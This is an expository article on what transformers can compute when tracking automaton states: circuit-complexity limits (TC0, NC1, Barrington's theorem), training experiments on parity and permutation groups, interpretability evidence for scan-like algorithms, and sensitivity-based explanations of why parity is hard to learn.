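- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs.
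- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size can solve when each gate has at most two inputs.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe NC1 is larger. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and O(log T) bits per number is no more powerful than a TC0 circuit. The only step in showing this that needs care is attention's sum over T positions, and TC0 circuits can add T numbers.

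The other half of the argument is David Barrington's 1986 theorem that any NC1 circuit can be converted into a list of permutations of five objects, each of which depends on only one input bit. The product of the permutations is the identity if the circuit outputs 0, and a five-cycle (which moves all five objects around a single loop) if it outputs 1.

For example, an AND gate combines the lists for its inputs x and y. Suppose the list for x multiplies to a if x is 1 and to the identity if x is 0, and the list for y does the same with b. The gate's list consists of the list for x, the list for y, a list for the inverse of x's product, and a list for the inverse of y's product, in that order. If either input is 0, the other input's product and its inverse cancel, leaving the identity. If both are 1, the result is a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ applied in turn. With a = 23451, which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3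 and so on, and b = 31524, the result is 35214. This is a five-cycle, like a and b, so the gate's list can serve as the input to another AND gate. A NOT gate needs only a small change to the list. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ T produces at most T² permutations.

In S3 this trick fails after one level. The combination a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹ is always a rotation, and rotations commute, so the next AND gate would always give the identity. In every solvable group, all such combinations equal the identity after some fixed number of levels, while in S5 some differ from the identity at every level.

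A network that tracks S5 can evaluate any NC1 circuit, so if it had constant depth, TC0 would equal NC1. This rules out constant depth only if TC0 and NC1 differ, and only for input lengths that grow without limit.

The smallest non-solvable automaton has five states, not 60 as Liu and colleagues write. Sixty is the number of permutations in A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. An automaton that tracks only one object as these permutations move it has five states and is already non-solvable. It is hard for the same reason as S5. A five-cycle moves every object, so tracking one object is enough to tell the five-cycle from the identity. Five is the minimum because all groups of permutations of four or fewer objects are solvable.

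Whether TC0 equals NC1 was still open in November 2026. Yang and colleagues describe it as a 40-year-old problem, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still has to assume that the classes differ. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits cannot compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant, as the blog Computational Complexity explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof settles an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question but does not separate TC0 from NC1.

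### How precision and attention type change the answer

Liu and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* studies the stricter question of which automata a single transformer can handle at every length. The answer depends on the arithmetic and the kind of attention. The paper sorts automata into four levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

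| Level | Typical operation in code | Basic part |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Write once: let x = 4, and never change it | A switch that stays on once it is on |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite: x = 4, later x = 2 | Flip-flop |
| Solvable | Increment: x = x + 5, within a limited range | Counter modulo a prime |
| General | Swap the values of x and y | Non-commutative simple group, such as A5 |

An r-trivial automaton, such as one that records whether the letter a has appeared, can never return to a state it has left. In an aperiodic automaton, repeating the same input sequence eventually stops changing the state. The flip-flop is aperiodic, and so is the gridworld, where pushing against a wall has no effect. Parity is not aperiodic, because each additional 1 flips the state again. The code examples are only a guide, because swaps among three or four variables generate S3 or S4, which are solvable,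 and swapping reaches the general level only with five or more variables.

The weakest transformers in this scheme use ordinary softmax attention and store every number in a fixed number of bits. Earlier work by Li and Cotterell and by Jerad and colleagues places them exactly at the r-trivial level. One head can detect whether a symbol has ever appeared, but the flip-flop construction needs T different values of j/T, which a fixed number of bits cannot distinguish as T grows. However, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud showed that if the hardware adds floating-point numbers from left to right in the standard way, the same kind of transformer can recognize some aperiodic languages that are not r-trivial. Its power therefore lies between the first two levels, depending on the rounding rules.

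Under mixed precision, values have a fixed number of bits except inside the attention sums. This lets the network count and gives it the same power as C-RASP, a small programming language for counting. It can simulate all r-trivial automata and some other aperiodic ones, such as a checker for brackets nested up to a fixed depth. But Yang and colleagues note that it cannot express the flip-flop, even though the flip-flop is one of the simplest parts in the Krohn–Rhodes theory.

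With on the order of log n bits for an input of length n, the best-understood model is averaging hard attention, in which each head averages the vectors at the positions with the highest score. A head can therefore retrieve the vector at a single top-scoring position, as a flip-flop requires, or average the whole input when all positions tie, as a counter requires. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that such transformers can simulate every solvable automaton. If TC0 and NC1 differ, they can simulate no others.

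The hard part of that proof is the modular counter, because a single network cannot contain a table that grows with the input. The proof uses an earlier result of Merrill and Sabharwal, which computes remainders in a few layers but only for numbers no larger than the current position. A running sum can exceed this limit, so the network counts the occurrences of each input value separately. For a counter modulo 3 with inputs 2, 1, 2, 2, the value 1 occurs once and the value 2 occurs three times. The remainders of these counts are 1 and 0, so the answer is 1·1 + 2·0 = 1, which is also the remainder of the full sum, 7. The counter takes eight layers, while the one by Liu and colleagues takes only one.

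Attention heads that can select only a single position are weaker because they cannot count. Transformers built only from such heads can simulate only aperiodic automata, so they cannot compute parity.

It is still unknown exactly which automata a fixed number of layers can simulate using softmax attention with logarithmic precision, a model closer to real transformers. If TC0 and NC1 differ, all of these automata are solvable, but nobody has shown whether every solvable automaton can be simulated by a single network that works for all input lengths. Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues does not settle this, because it uses different weights for each length.

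Real transformers often compute with 16-bit numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein's estimate for logarithmic-depth networks suggests that this limit matters only for long inputs, even though 16-bit precision would seem to put these transformers at the lowest level. For the lengths that models actually process, it matters more whether training finds any of these solutions.

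## Does training find shortcuts, and which ones?

Training finds shortcuts for a wide range of automata, although many runs fail. It is harder to tell which ones. For permutations, the best evidence suggests that training finds something like the logarithmic-depth scan, even for S3, where a fixed number of layers would be enough.

### Nineteen automata at length 100

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 semiautomata: counters modulo 2 to 8, two or three parallel parity counters, corridors with four and nine places, a checker for nested brackets, and seven groups where input order matters, including S3, S4, A5 and S5. The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 to 16 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512 numbers per position. Every batch contained new random sequences of 100 symbols, and the network received the correct state at every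 position. The main text reports a million or fewer training sequences and the appendix reports 600,000 to five million, but both figures are far too small for memorization.

For every task, the best of 20 runs at some depth scored above 99% on new sequences from the training distribution, but the median run was often much worse. The table gives both scores, in per cent.

| Automaton | 4 layers: best / median | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
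|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with nine places | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 86.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| A5 | 46.7 / 30.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S4 | 27.1 / 22.9 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 98.7 / 88.1 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| S5 | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 97.2 / 91.3 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

The score is the share of individual states that the network gets right, so 99% still allows an average of one wrong state per sequence. Even a perfect score on the 2,048 test sequences doesn't prove exact simulation, because random sequences rarely contain unusual counts.

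The scores rule out the step-by-step method. A network that advanced one symbol per layer would compute only the first 16 of the 100 states in 16 layers. On S5 it would score about 17%, counting lucky guesses at the other states. A network could process a block of symbols in each layer, but the 13-layer network that reached 99.3% on S5 would need blocks of about eight symbols. With eight possible input symbols, there are nearly 17 million such blocks, far too many for a lookup table in an MLP of width 512. The network must therefore use the structure of the group in some way.

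The number of layers needed did not follow the theoretical division between solvable and non-solvable groups. A5 is not solvable, yet the best runs passed 99% accuracy with seven layers. A4, the group of even permutations of four objects, is solvable and contained in A5, but it needed ten. S4 and S5 both needed 13. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels may explain part of this, because naming one of 60 states gives the network more information than naming one of 12. An experiment at a single sequence length also cannot show whether the required depth is constant or grows logarithmically with length.

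Seven layers is what the scan needs for 100 symbols, but this may be a coincidence. The line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own A5 networks would put the limit for seven layers at about 27 permutations. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues used only three of the 60 permutations as input symbols. Four such symbols in a row have just 81 combinations, so a single layer might merge several symbols at once. The depth a trained network needs evidently depends on the training set-up as well as the automaton.

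### Unstable training

Training on parity can be unreliable. In theory, one layer can compute parity, but the median one-layer network scored 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra layers did not always help. With three parity counters running side by side, the best run scored 100% with ten layers but only 80.6% with 16, and the median at 16 layers was 48.4%.

Accuracy also fell at times during training, even in some runs that eventually succeeded. Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped with some groups but hurt on the bracket and corridor tasks. Liu and colleagues also succeeded on longer sequences in most settings, but training became too unstable and compute-intensive for a full study.

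It isn't obvious that training should find shortcuts. Even deciding whether an automaton is aperiodic is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method for doing so is very unlikely to exist. But this result concerns the hardest cases as automata grow, and none of the 19 automata has more than 120 states.

### Learning from incomplete labels

The main experiments supply the full state as a label after every symbol, which real data rarely do. Liu and colleagues therefore weakened the labels in two ways and compared transformers with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common kind of RNN.

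They first replaced the state labels with partial information about the state. For S5, the label gave only the first of the five values in the permutation. For a corridor with nine places, it showed only whether the walker was at either end, and for a counter modulo 4, only whether the count was zero. On sequences of length 40, the best of 25 transformers reached at least 99.6% accuracy on every such task, and the LSTM reached 100%. The network can still infer the hidden part of the state from these labels, because that part affects later labels. For example, a walker who has just left one end of the corridor will reach the other end at a different time from a walker in the middle.

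Missing labels were a bigger problem for the transformers. In this experiment, each of the 100 states in a training sequence was labeled only with some probability. The LSTM stayed accurate on both parity and S5 as this probability fell. The transformers handled parity, but their accuracy on S5 dropped sharply when labels became rare. The same weights solve S5 however many labels the data contain, so a transformer can still represent the solution, but sparse labels make it harder for training to find.

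Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this difference in over 200,000 training runs. For each task, they searched for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 configurations succeed. Trained only on the final answer, their six-layer transformer failed at modular addition in all but the smallest cases, while one-layer recurrent networks learned much larger ones. When every input number had the running total as its label, the transformer could learn to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5, but it needed about two million examples, compared with 1,700 when it could write out the running totals as tokens.

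The transformers also needed much more data to learn a range of lengths than to learn one fixed length. Recurrent networks used what they learned at one length to do better at others, while transformers gained little or got worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to learn separate solutions for different lengths. This fits the definition of a shortcut, which allows a different network for each length, but they inferred it from data requirements without examining the networks' internals.

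### Does the depth match the theory?

Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, tested the logarithmic prediction on a more general kind of machine. The state of a weighted automaton is a vector of real numbers, and each symbol multiplies it by a matrix. Starting from the vector α, the state after t symbols is

α A_{σ_1} A_{σ_2} … A_{σ_t},

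where A_σ is the matrix for symbol σ. An ordinary automaton is the special case in which the vector has a single 1, marking the current state, and zeros elsewhere. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the scan works here too. Rizvi and colleagues prove that a transformer with O(log T) layers can approximate the states of any weighted automaton to any desired precision.

They then trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers on ten automata from a machine-learning competition. The sequences had 64 symbols, so the scan would take six layers. The target was a mean squared error below 0.001. Two automata needed six layers, as predicted, two needed only two, and two needed eight. No network reached the target on the other four. The automaton's size did not explain how many layers it needed, since one with 14 states needed two layers while the smallest, with six states, was among those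 four. An absolute error target also makes the automata hard to compare, because it is easier to meet when the state vectors contain small numbers.

A simpler test matched the theory more closely. For an automaton that counts the zeros in a binary string of length T, the error fell as layers were added, then levelled off near log₂ T layers (four for length 16, five for 32 and six for 64). But a single layer of uniform attention can count, so the theory doesn't require this many layers for the task. The match may have more to do with how training uses extra layers than with how many the task needs.

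A5 is a better test because the depth a transformer needs for it probably grows with sequence length. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers with one to eight layers on A5 sequences of up to 128 permutations. The maximum length at which they got over 90% of training sequences right grew with depth, roughly following the theoretical curve. The comparison leaves out deeper models that did worse than shallower ones, so it shows only what depth makes possible, and typical results may differ. The depth limit in *Ceiling of a Task* appeared even when training supplied the state at every step, so sparse labels cannot be the only obstacle.

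### What each algorithm would look like inside a network

Accuracy and depth cannot show which algorithm a network uses. Li and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in transformers that compose permutations. They generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations for each of S3 and S5, and used 90% for training and the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments started with Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, pretrained on ordinary text. They trained it further to output the ordering after every permutation.

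Researchers used two main methods to examine the trained networks. One is probing, which trains a linear classifier to predict a quantity, such as the current state, from the vector at some position after layer l. If the classifier does well on new sequences, that layer contains the quantity in a simple form. But the network may not use it, so probing alone cannot establish how the network reaches its answer.

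Prefix patching tests what the network uses. It starts with a clean sequence and a corrupted copy in which only the first permutation is different, so that the two usually lead to different final orderings. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted sequence, but at one layer replaces the vectors at positions 1 to t with those from the clean run. Let d be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The effect of the patch is

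(d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted).

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect. Since only the first permutation differs, the patch works only if it covers the place where that permutation's effect is now stored. Repeating the test at every layer and for every t traces how this information moves towards the final position.

Li and colleagues consider four algorithms, including a sequential algorithm that applies one permutation per layer and a parallel algorithm that finds all the states in a fixed number of layers, as the hand-built network for S3 does. A third, the associative algorithm, is the scan.

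The fourth algorithm, parity-associative, uses the parity of permutations. A permutation is even or odd according to the number of two-object swaps that make it up. The final ordering is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations, and even otherwise. A network can compute this in a few layers with an ordinary parity counter, which rules out half the possible orderings. It then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

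Each algorithm predicts a different pattern for a sequence of length T:

| Algorithm | What a probe can read after layer l | Where the first permutation's effect is after layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The first l states | Position l |
| Parallel | All states, after a fixed number of layers | The final position, after the same number of layers |
| Associative | The first 2^l states | Around position 2^l |
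| Parity-associative | The first 2^l states, but the parity of every state after a few layers | Parity at the final position early on, the rest around position 2^l |

After two layers of the eight-symbol scan, for example, position 4 holds all the information about the first symbol that position 8 will use, so a patch that stops at position 3 has no effect.

Under patching, the parity-associative algorithm's results depend on whether the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity. If they do, the pattern looks like that of a scan. If they differ, a patch applied after the early layers can restore only the rest of the answer, because the parity has already reached the final position. The patch's average effect over both cases is therefore about one half.

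### Scans with and without parity

Every network that Li and colleagues examined in this way matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, on both S3 and S5. Probing and patching always identified the same pattern. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data sometimes produced different algorithms. No network showed signs of the sequential algorithm or a fully parallel one.

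This is surprising for S3, because four layers are enough to simulate it at any length and Pythia-160M has 12. The hand-built solution also starts by computing parity, then uses it to give each rotation a sign before adding them. The parity-associative networks learn something like this first step, but then switch to a scan. Seven layers are enough to scan 100 permutations, so the networks could solve the task without the signed sum.

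In the parity-associative networks trained on S3, the state probe gave the correct ordering a probability of about one third after about the second layer. We would expect this if the layer contained only parity, because three of the six orderings are even and three are odd. Near the final layer, the vectors for the six orderings formed a triangular prism, with the even orderings on one triangular face and the odd orderings on the other. On S5, parity again had its own direction, and the vectors also formed four clusters according to the place of the first object, with two of the five places sharing a cluster.

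The two groups also differed in their attention patterns. The parity-associative networks had heads that attended almost only to odd permutations, as counting parity requires. Li and colleagues scored each head by how often, across different sequence lengths, it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest-scoring heads reached 90.1% on S3 and 83.6% on S5, compared with 3.3% and 5.9% in the associative networks. In the associative networks, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, with the links in later layers spaced further apart. The trees had redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because the network computes the answers for many positions at once.

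The algorithm a network learns affects its accuracy on longer sequences. Li and colleagues measured the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, both for the exact state and for its parity. In the associative networks, the two cutoffs were the same. In the parity-associative networks, the cutoff for the state was shorter, so on somewhat longer sequences they still got the parity right but the ordering wrong. The associative networks generally remained accurate for longer, but accuracy dropped steeply in both kinds not far from the training length.

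### What decides between the two algorithms

The difference appears early in training. Associative networks improve on states and parities together, while parity-associative networks learn the parity of all 100 states before they learn the states. Li and colleagues used these early error patterns to classify a larger set of networks after 10,000 training steps, so the results below do not come from full probing and patching of every network.

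Architecture and starting weights affected which algorithm a model learned more than size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights.

Training a network on an intermediate task could influence which algorithm it learned. Networks first trained to predict only the parity of the final ordering went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Networks always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next word in artificial documents whose "words" were the six permutations of S3. Each document mixed a few topics, and each topic favoured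 certain permutations. Predicting completely random permutations had no effect, so the structure of the documents must have mattered, though it is unclear why. Gradually lengthening the sequences from 10 to 100 permutations did not settle the choice either, since two of five GPT-2 runs learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

A result about much simpler networks may help explain why parity often comes first. Marchetti and colleagues analysed how two-layer networks learn to multiply group elements. They split the task into irreducible representations, which map group elements to matrices in a way that preserves multiplication and cannot be broken into smaller pieces. Under their assumptions, the network learns one representation at a time. With a standard encoding of the inputs, it favours the smallest ones, more strongly as sequences get longer. For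 S3 and S5, the smallest useful representation is parity, which maps even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. The parity-associative networks learn in this order, but the associative ones do not. The theorem also does not cover transformers.

For deeper networks, Marchetti and colleagues construct solutions but do not analyse whether training finds them. They leave open when training would lead a transformer to a constant-depth algebraic shortcut rather than a scan or a step-by-step method.

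### Heads that find the walls

The clearest example of a trained network using something other than a scan comes from corridors. The two-layer solution for a corridor first adds up all the moves, then uses the latest moment when the walker was at a wall. Liu and colleagues looked for these steps in a four-layer transformer trained on a corridor with nine places. A head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, as a running sum requires. In the last layer, some heads attended strongly to moments when the walker was at the left wall, and others to moments when it was at the right wall. After such a moment, these heads gave no attention to anything before it.

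The network seems to have learned the main idea of the construction, but it cannot have copied it exactly, because the hand-built second layer has 17 heads for nine places and each layer of the trained network has eight. Liu and colleagues inspected the attention patterns by eye and did not test whether the network depends on the heads that produced them. They do not claim that training found the construction in their proof, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

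### What these patterns cannot prove

Li and colleagues point out that the patterns they looked for are necessary for an algorithm but not sufficient to show that a network uses it. A network that merged three neighbours at a time, or overlapping groups of different sizes, would also cover stretches that grow exponentially with each layer. Patching shows where information goes but not how the network combines it. Their description of the parity-associative networks leaves the merging step vague, because different runs represented the remaining information differently and seemed to process it by a fragile method, perhaps partly by memorization.

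When a linear probe fails to find something, that is also only weak evidence that it is absent. The final ordering determines its parity, so a network that represents the ordering must also contain the parity. Yet in some associative networks, the probe could not read parity from any layer. A nonlinear encoding would explain this, and could also cause the probe to miss other intermediate results.

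The evidence for scans is good enough to reject step-by-step simulation in the networks studied, but it does not show exactly what they compute. Researchers have disagreed about this even for simpler networks. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) describes one such disagreement, over networks trained to multiply elements of finite groups. Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' behaviour in terms of representations, and others later proposed an explanation based on quotient groups, which treat certain elements as equivalent. Both explanations came from studying the internals of trained networks.

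It also does not show that language models use scans when they read ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories about objects in seven boxes. Sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2" change the contents, and the model must finally say what one of the boxes contains. The models had no special training for the task. In CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, probes at the final word detected whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. The model apparently did not keep a full record of what was in the boxes as it read.

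The model did not work through the changes layer by layer either. If it had, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but there was no such order. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question has specified the box. They suspect that the results differ from those of the permutation experiments because the sentences name the objects they affect.

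The algebra of the two tasks supports the same conclusion. Each sentence sets a named object's location regardless of where the object was before, so every object is a flip-flop with more than two values. A correct solution only has to find the latest sentence about each object, which takes a fixed number of layers. A permutation in S5, by contrast, moves whatever object is in a given place, so its effect on an object depends on all the permutations before it.

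However, the models did not learn this exact lookup. When a sentence removes an object from a box, the models attach a tag that makes them less likely to name that object, regardless of the box. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict several kinds of error, confirmed them in behavioural tests, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

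## Why do learned counters fail on unusual inputs?

A transformer can solve parity by counting the 1s, which the automaton never does. On strings of 100 bits, it then has to handle up to 101 different counts, and random training strings contain only some of them. This is probably why transformers that score almost perfectly on fair random bits fail when most of the bits are 1s or most are 0s.

### A table with missing rows

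In the one-layer network for parity, attention can add up the 1s in any string, but the MLP that reduces the sum modulo 2 can fail on counts missing from the training data. Its hidden units are piecewise linear or nearly so, which means its output can switch between "odd" and "even" only a limited number of times. After the last switch, the output follows a straight line. Training fits the switches to the counts in the data but doesn't extend the pattern to other counts. A straight line crosses the boundary between odd and even at most once, so about half the answers outside the fitted range will be right by chance.

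In strings of 100 fair bits, the number of 1s has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 · ¼) = 5. About 96% of strings have between 40 and 60 1s, and a million strings contain, on average, less than one with 75 or more. The probability of exactly 90 is

C(100, 90) / 2^100 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-17,

so it would take about 7 × 10^16 random strings to expect a single example. Rare counts could also account for some of the mistakes on ordinary test strings. Liu and colleagues point out that a network that never met an outlier count in training should be expected to get it wrong when one turns up in the test data.

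A string with only ten 1s is as rare as one with 90. But training supplies the state after every symbol, and nearly every string passes through a count of 10, usually around position 20. A count of 90 cannot occur before position 90. The MLP therefore trains on many low counts, but mostly at early positions.

This wouldn't matter if attention output the sum, as it does in the hand-built network. But a head that spreads its attention evenly outputs an average. Ten 1s give an average of 0.5 at position 20 and 0.1 at position 100. To recover the count in the second case, the MLP has to combine an average and a position that almost never occur together in training.

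A periodic activation function such as a sine would make the table unnecessary and give the right answer even for counts missing from the data. Training would still have to find the period precisely, because a small error in the period would put the wave further out of phase as the count grew. Liu and colleagues mention periodic units as a theoretical option, but they trained networks with standard activations.

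### Changing the share of 1s

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 fair bits, then tested them on strings of the same length in which each bit was 1 with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as this probability moved away from one half, while an LSTM stayed perfect at every probability. At a probability of 0.9, the average string has 36 1s. Only about one in 11 million fair strings has at least that many, so even the largest training runs, which used five million strings, probably included none.

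In a second test, Liu and colleagues fixed the number of 1s and scattered them at random over the string. The transformers again got worse as the number moved away from 20, the average in training, and the LSTM again made no mistakes. Low counts caused more errors than high ones, even though every training string passes through low counts. They suggest that the transformers had learned to associate low counts with early positions. Shifting the position encodings by a random amount during training, which loosens this association, significantly improved accuracy on low counts.

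These results fit the counting explanation but don't prove it. At a fixed length, the count, the share of 1s and the typical run length all change together. A string with 36 1s among 40 bits has long runs of 1s, which are rare in fair strings, so a network that relied on local patterns could fail in the same way. Testing the string 101010… would help separate the two explanations, because it has an unusual pattern with an ordinary count at every position. Liu and colleagues present the count as a hypothesis, and accuracy curves cannot show whether a network stores a count.

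The failures are evidence against the networks having learned an exact logarithmic-depth scan. For parity, each merge in a scan combines two maps, and each map either keeps the two states or swaps them. All four combinations are common at every stage in strings where 0s and 1s are equally likely. A network that had learned to merge them correctly would work for any share of 1s. Li and colleagues found scan-like patterns in networks trained on permutations, but the parity networks must either do something else or perform the scan inexactly.

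### How a recurrent network comes to reuse its states

A recurrent network would have the same problem if it kept a running count in its hidden vector. It avoids this if the hidden vector keeps returning to a small set of points that represent "odd" and "even". With two states and two symbols, it has only four transitions to learn, and a string of 40 fair bits almost always contains all four. Adding more 1s at test time changes how often each transition occurs but introduces no new ones.

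In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe studied how such a set of states forms during training. They trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 units to compute parity on every bit string of up to ten bits, about 2,000 strings. The trained network computed parity correctly on strings of up to 10,000 bits. At each stage of training, they treated each distinct hidden vector as a state and extracted the resulting automaton.

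The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every string, so the network was effectively memorizing the data. Around the time the training error reached zero, hidden vectors began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the network had become a finite automaton, and its error fell at all the longer test lengths at the same time.

The explanation for the merging is that the network is continuous, so nearby hidden vectors produce similar outputs. For example, suppose the network answers correctly after the string 0 but not after 11, which also has even parity. Moving the hidden vector for 11 towards the one for 0 improves the answer for 11. It can also improve the answers for longer strings, since adding the same symbols to 0 and to 11 always gives two strings of equal parity. Merging the vectors of strings with different parity has no such benefit. All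 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged had the same correct outputs for every possible continuation.

In van Rossem and Saxe's simplified model, such a pair merges if

N · G^(n−m) > C.

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, G is the scale of the initial weights (below 1), m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore needs enough data and small enough initial weights, and it starts with longer strings. The experiments showed a sharp boundary of this kind. Networks on one side of it fitted all their training strings but did no better than guessing on strings of length 100, so recurrence alone does not guarantee the right solution.

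The final automaton still had many more than two states, but the extra states were duplicates, and a standard algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe obtained similar results for randomly generated automata. They did not study LSTMs like the ones Liu and colleagues used, but the same process may well explain why those LSTMs were so robust.

It is less clear how the idea applies to transformers, which do not move from state to state by repeating one map. In a single small experiment on a different task, modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe saw merging in a one-layer transformer's attention patterns but no clear merging in its hidden vectors.

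### Why nearby weights do not compute parity

Unseen counts may explain where a parity network fails. A second theory, based on sensitivity, addresses why exact parity is hard to learn. The sensitivity of a function f at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity, as_n(f), is the mean of this number over all inputs of length n.

| Function | Average sensitivity for 3 bits | For n bits |
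|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | n |
| Majority (are most bits 1?) | 1.5 | Proportional to √n |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity on every input, because flipping any single bit changes the answer. Attention is poorly suited to computing it. When a head averages over n positions, flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/n, and the rest of the network has to amplify that small change into the opposite answer. Layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position, can do this. It divides the vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so tiny differences become large when the entries are nearly equal.

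Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that

C · E[Blowup²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where E is the average over all inputs, Blowup measures the total amplification by the normalization steps, H is the number of attention heads, and C increases with the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly like √(n / log n). Longer strings therefore require larger weights, more amplification, or both. For majority and the first bit, it does not grow.

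Strong amplification makes a network fragile. Hahn and Rofin measure this as sharpness: they add a small random change Δ of size ρ to the weights θ and compute the mean squared change in the output T,

E[(T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²].

For a sufficiently wide network that computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, they prove that the error caused by changing the weights by ρ approaches a value close to 1 or higher on long inputs, however small ρ is. Replacing every answer with 0, halfway between odd and even, would give an error of 1. Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that a small change to one weight ruined their hand-built parity network, and the theorem shows that every transformer for parity has this kind of weakness.

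Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of its error. If the loss is low only in a tiny region, the loss at nearby weights is little indication that a solution is close. Hahn and Rofin argue that this makes parity hard to learn. Because the region is so small, a network whose weights are slightly off the exact solution will also fail once inputs are long enough.

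Hahn and Rofin trained a separate transformer for each length from 4 to 30 and repeated each run ten times. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit, and the average of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In runs on parity at length 25, sharpness shot up just as the loss fell to zero. These measurements exclude runs that did not converge. Sharpness stayed low even at length 300 when the network wrote out the running parity, since each new value depends on just one input bit and the previous value.

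In another experiment, they trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Across all inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when there were few training examples. That is, their outputs changed less often when a bit was flipped. A parity network might make the same kind of error on an unfamiliar count. Its MLP follows a straight line beyond the last count it fitted, which would make its answers change too rarely.

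### Limits of the sensitivity theory

Deeper transformers can represent parity despite the function's high sensitivity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer's average sensitivity on inputs of length n is at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, so one layer cannot compute parity at every length. Liu and colleagues' one-layer network avoids this limit because its MLP widens as the input gets longer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity without layer normalization, using position encodings whose size grows at most polynomially with input length. For transformers with four or more layers, the obstacle must therefore lie in training.

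Hahn and Rofin analyse the shape of the loss around a solution, not the training process. Their theorems apply in the limit of long inputs, to transformers that have no causal mask and give a single answer per string. The theorems do not rule out the success of Liu and colleagues, who trained their networks with a label after every symbol. The earliest labels depend on only a few bits and so have low sensitivity, which may give training an easier starting point.

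Transformers can also fail to learn tasks with low sensitivity. The theory makes predictions for nine of the tasks that Altabaa and colleagues tested, and six of those predictions matched the results of in-distribution training. Transformers failed to learn the other three tasks, although the theory does not class them as hard. These included binary addition and the parity of two or three bits at positions named in the input. Transformers could learn the parity of a few bits when the positions were the same in every example, but at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length of 64 or more. Altabaa and colleagues still suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the right explanation for ordinary parity.

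Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger theorem in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. For almost every choice of weights, once inputs are long enough, there are some on which flipping any single bit leaves the transformer's answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it at every length occupy zero volume, and random initialization has no chance of producing them. The paper also shows that this is a real bias of transformers, because a completely random function on long strings has only about a 63% chance of having such an input.

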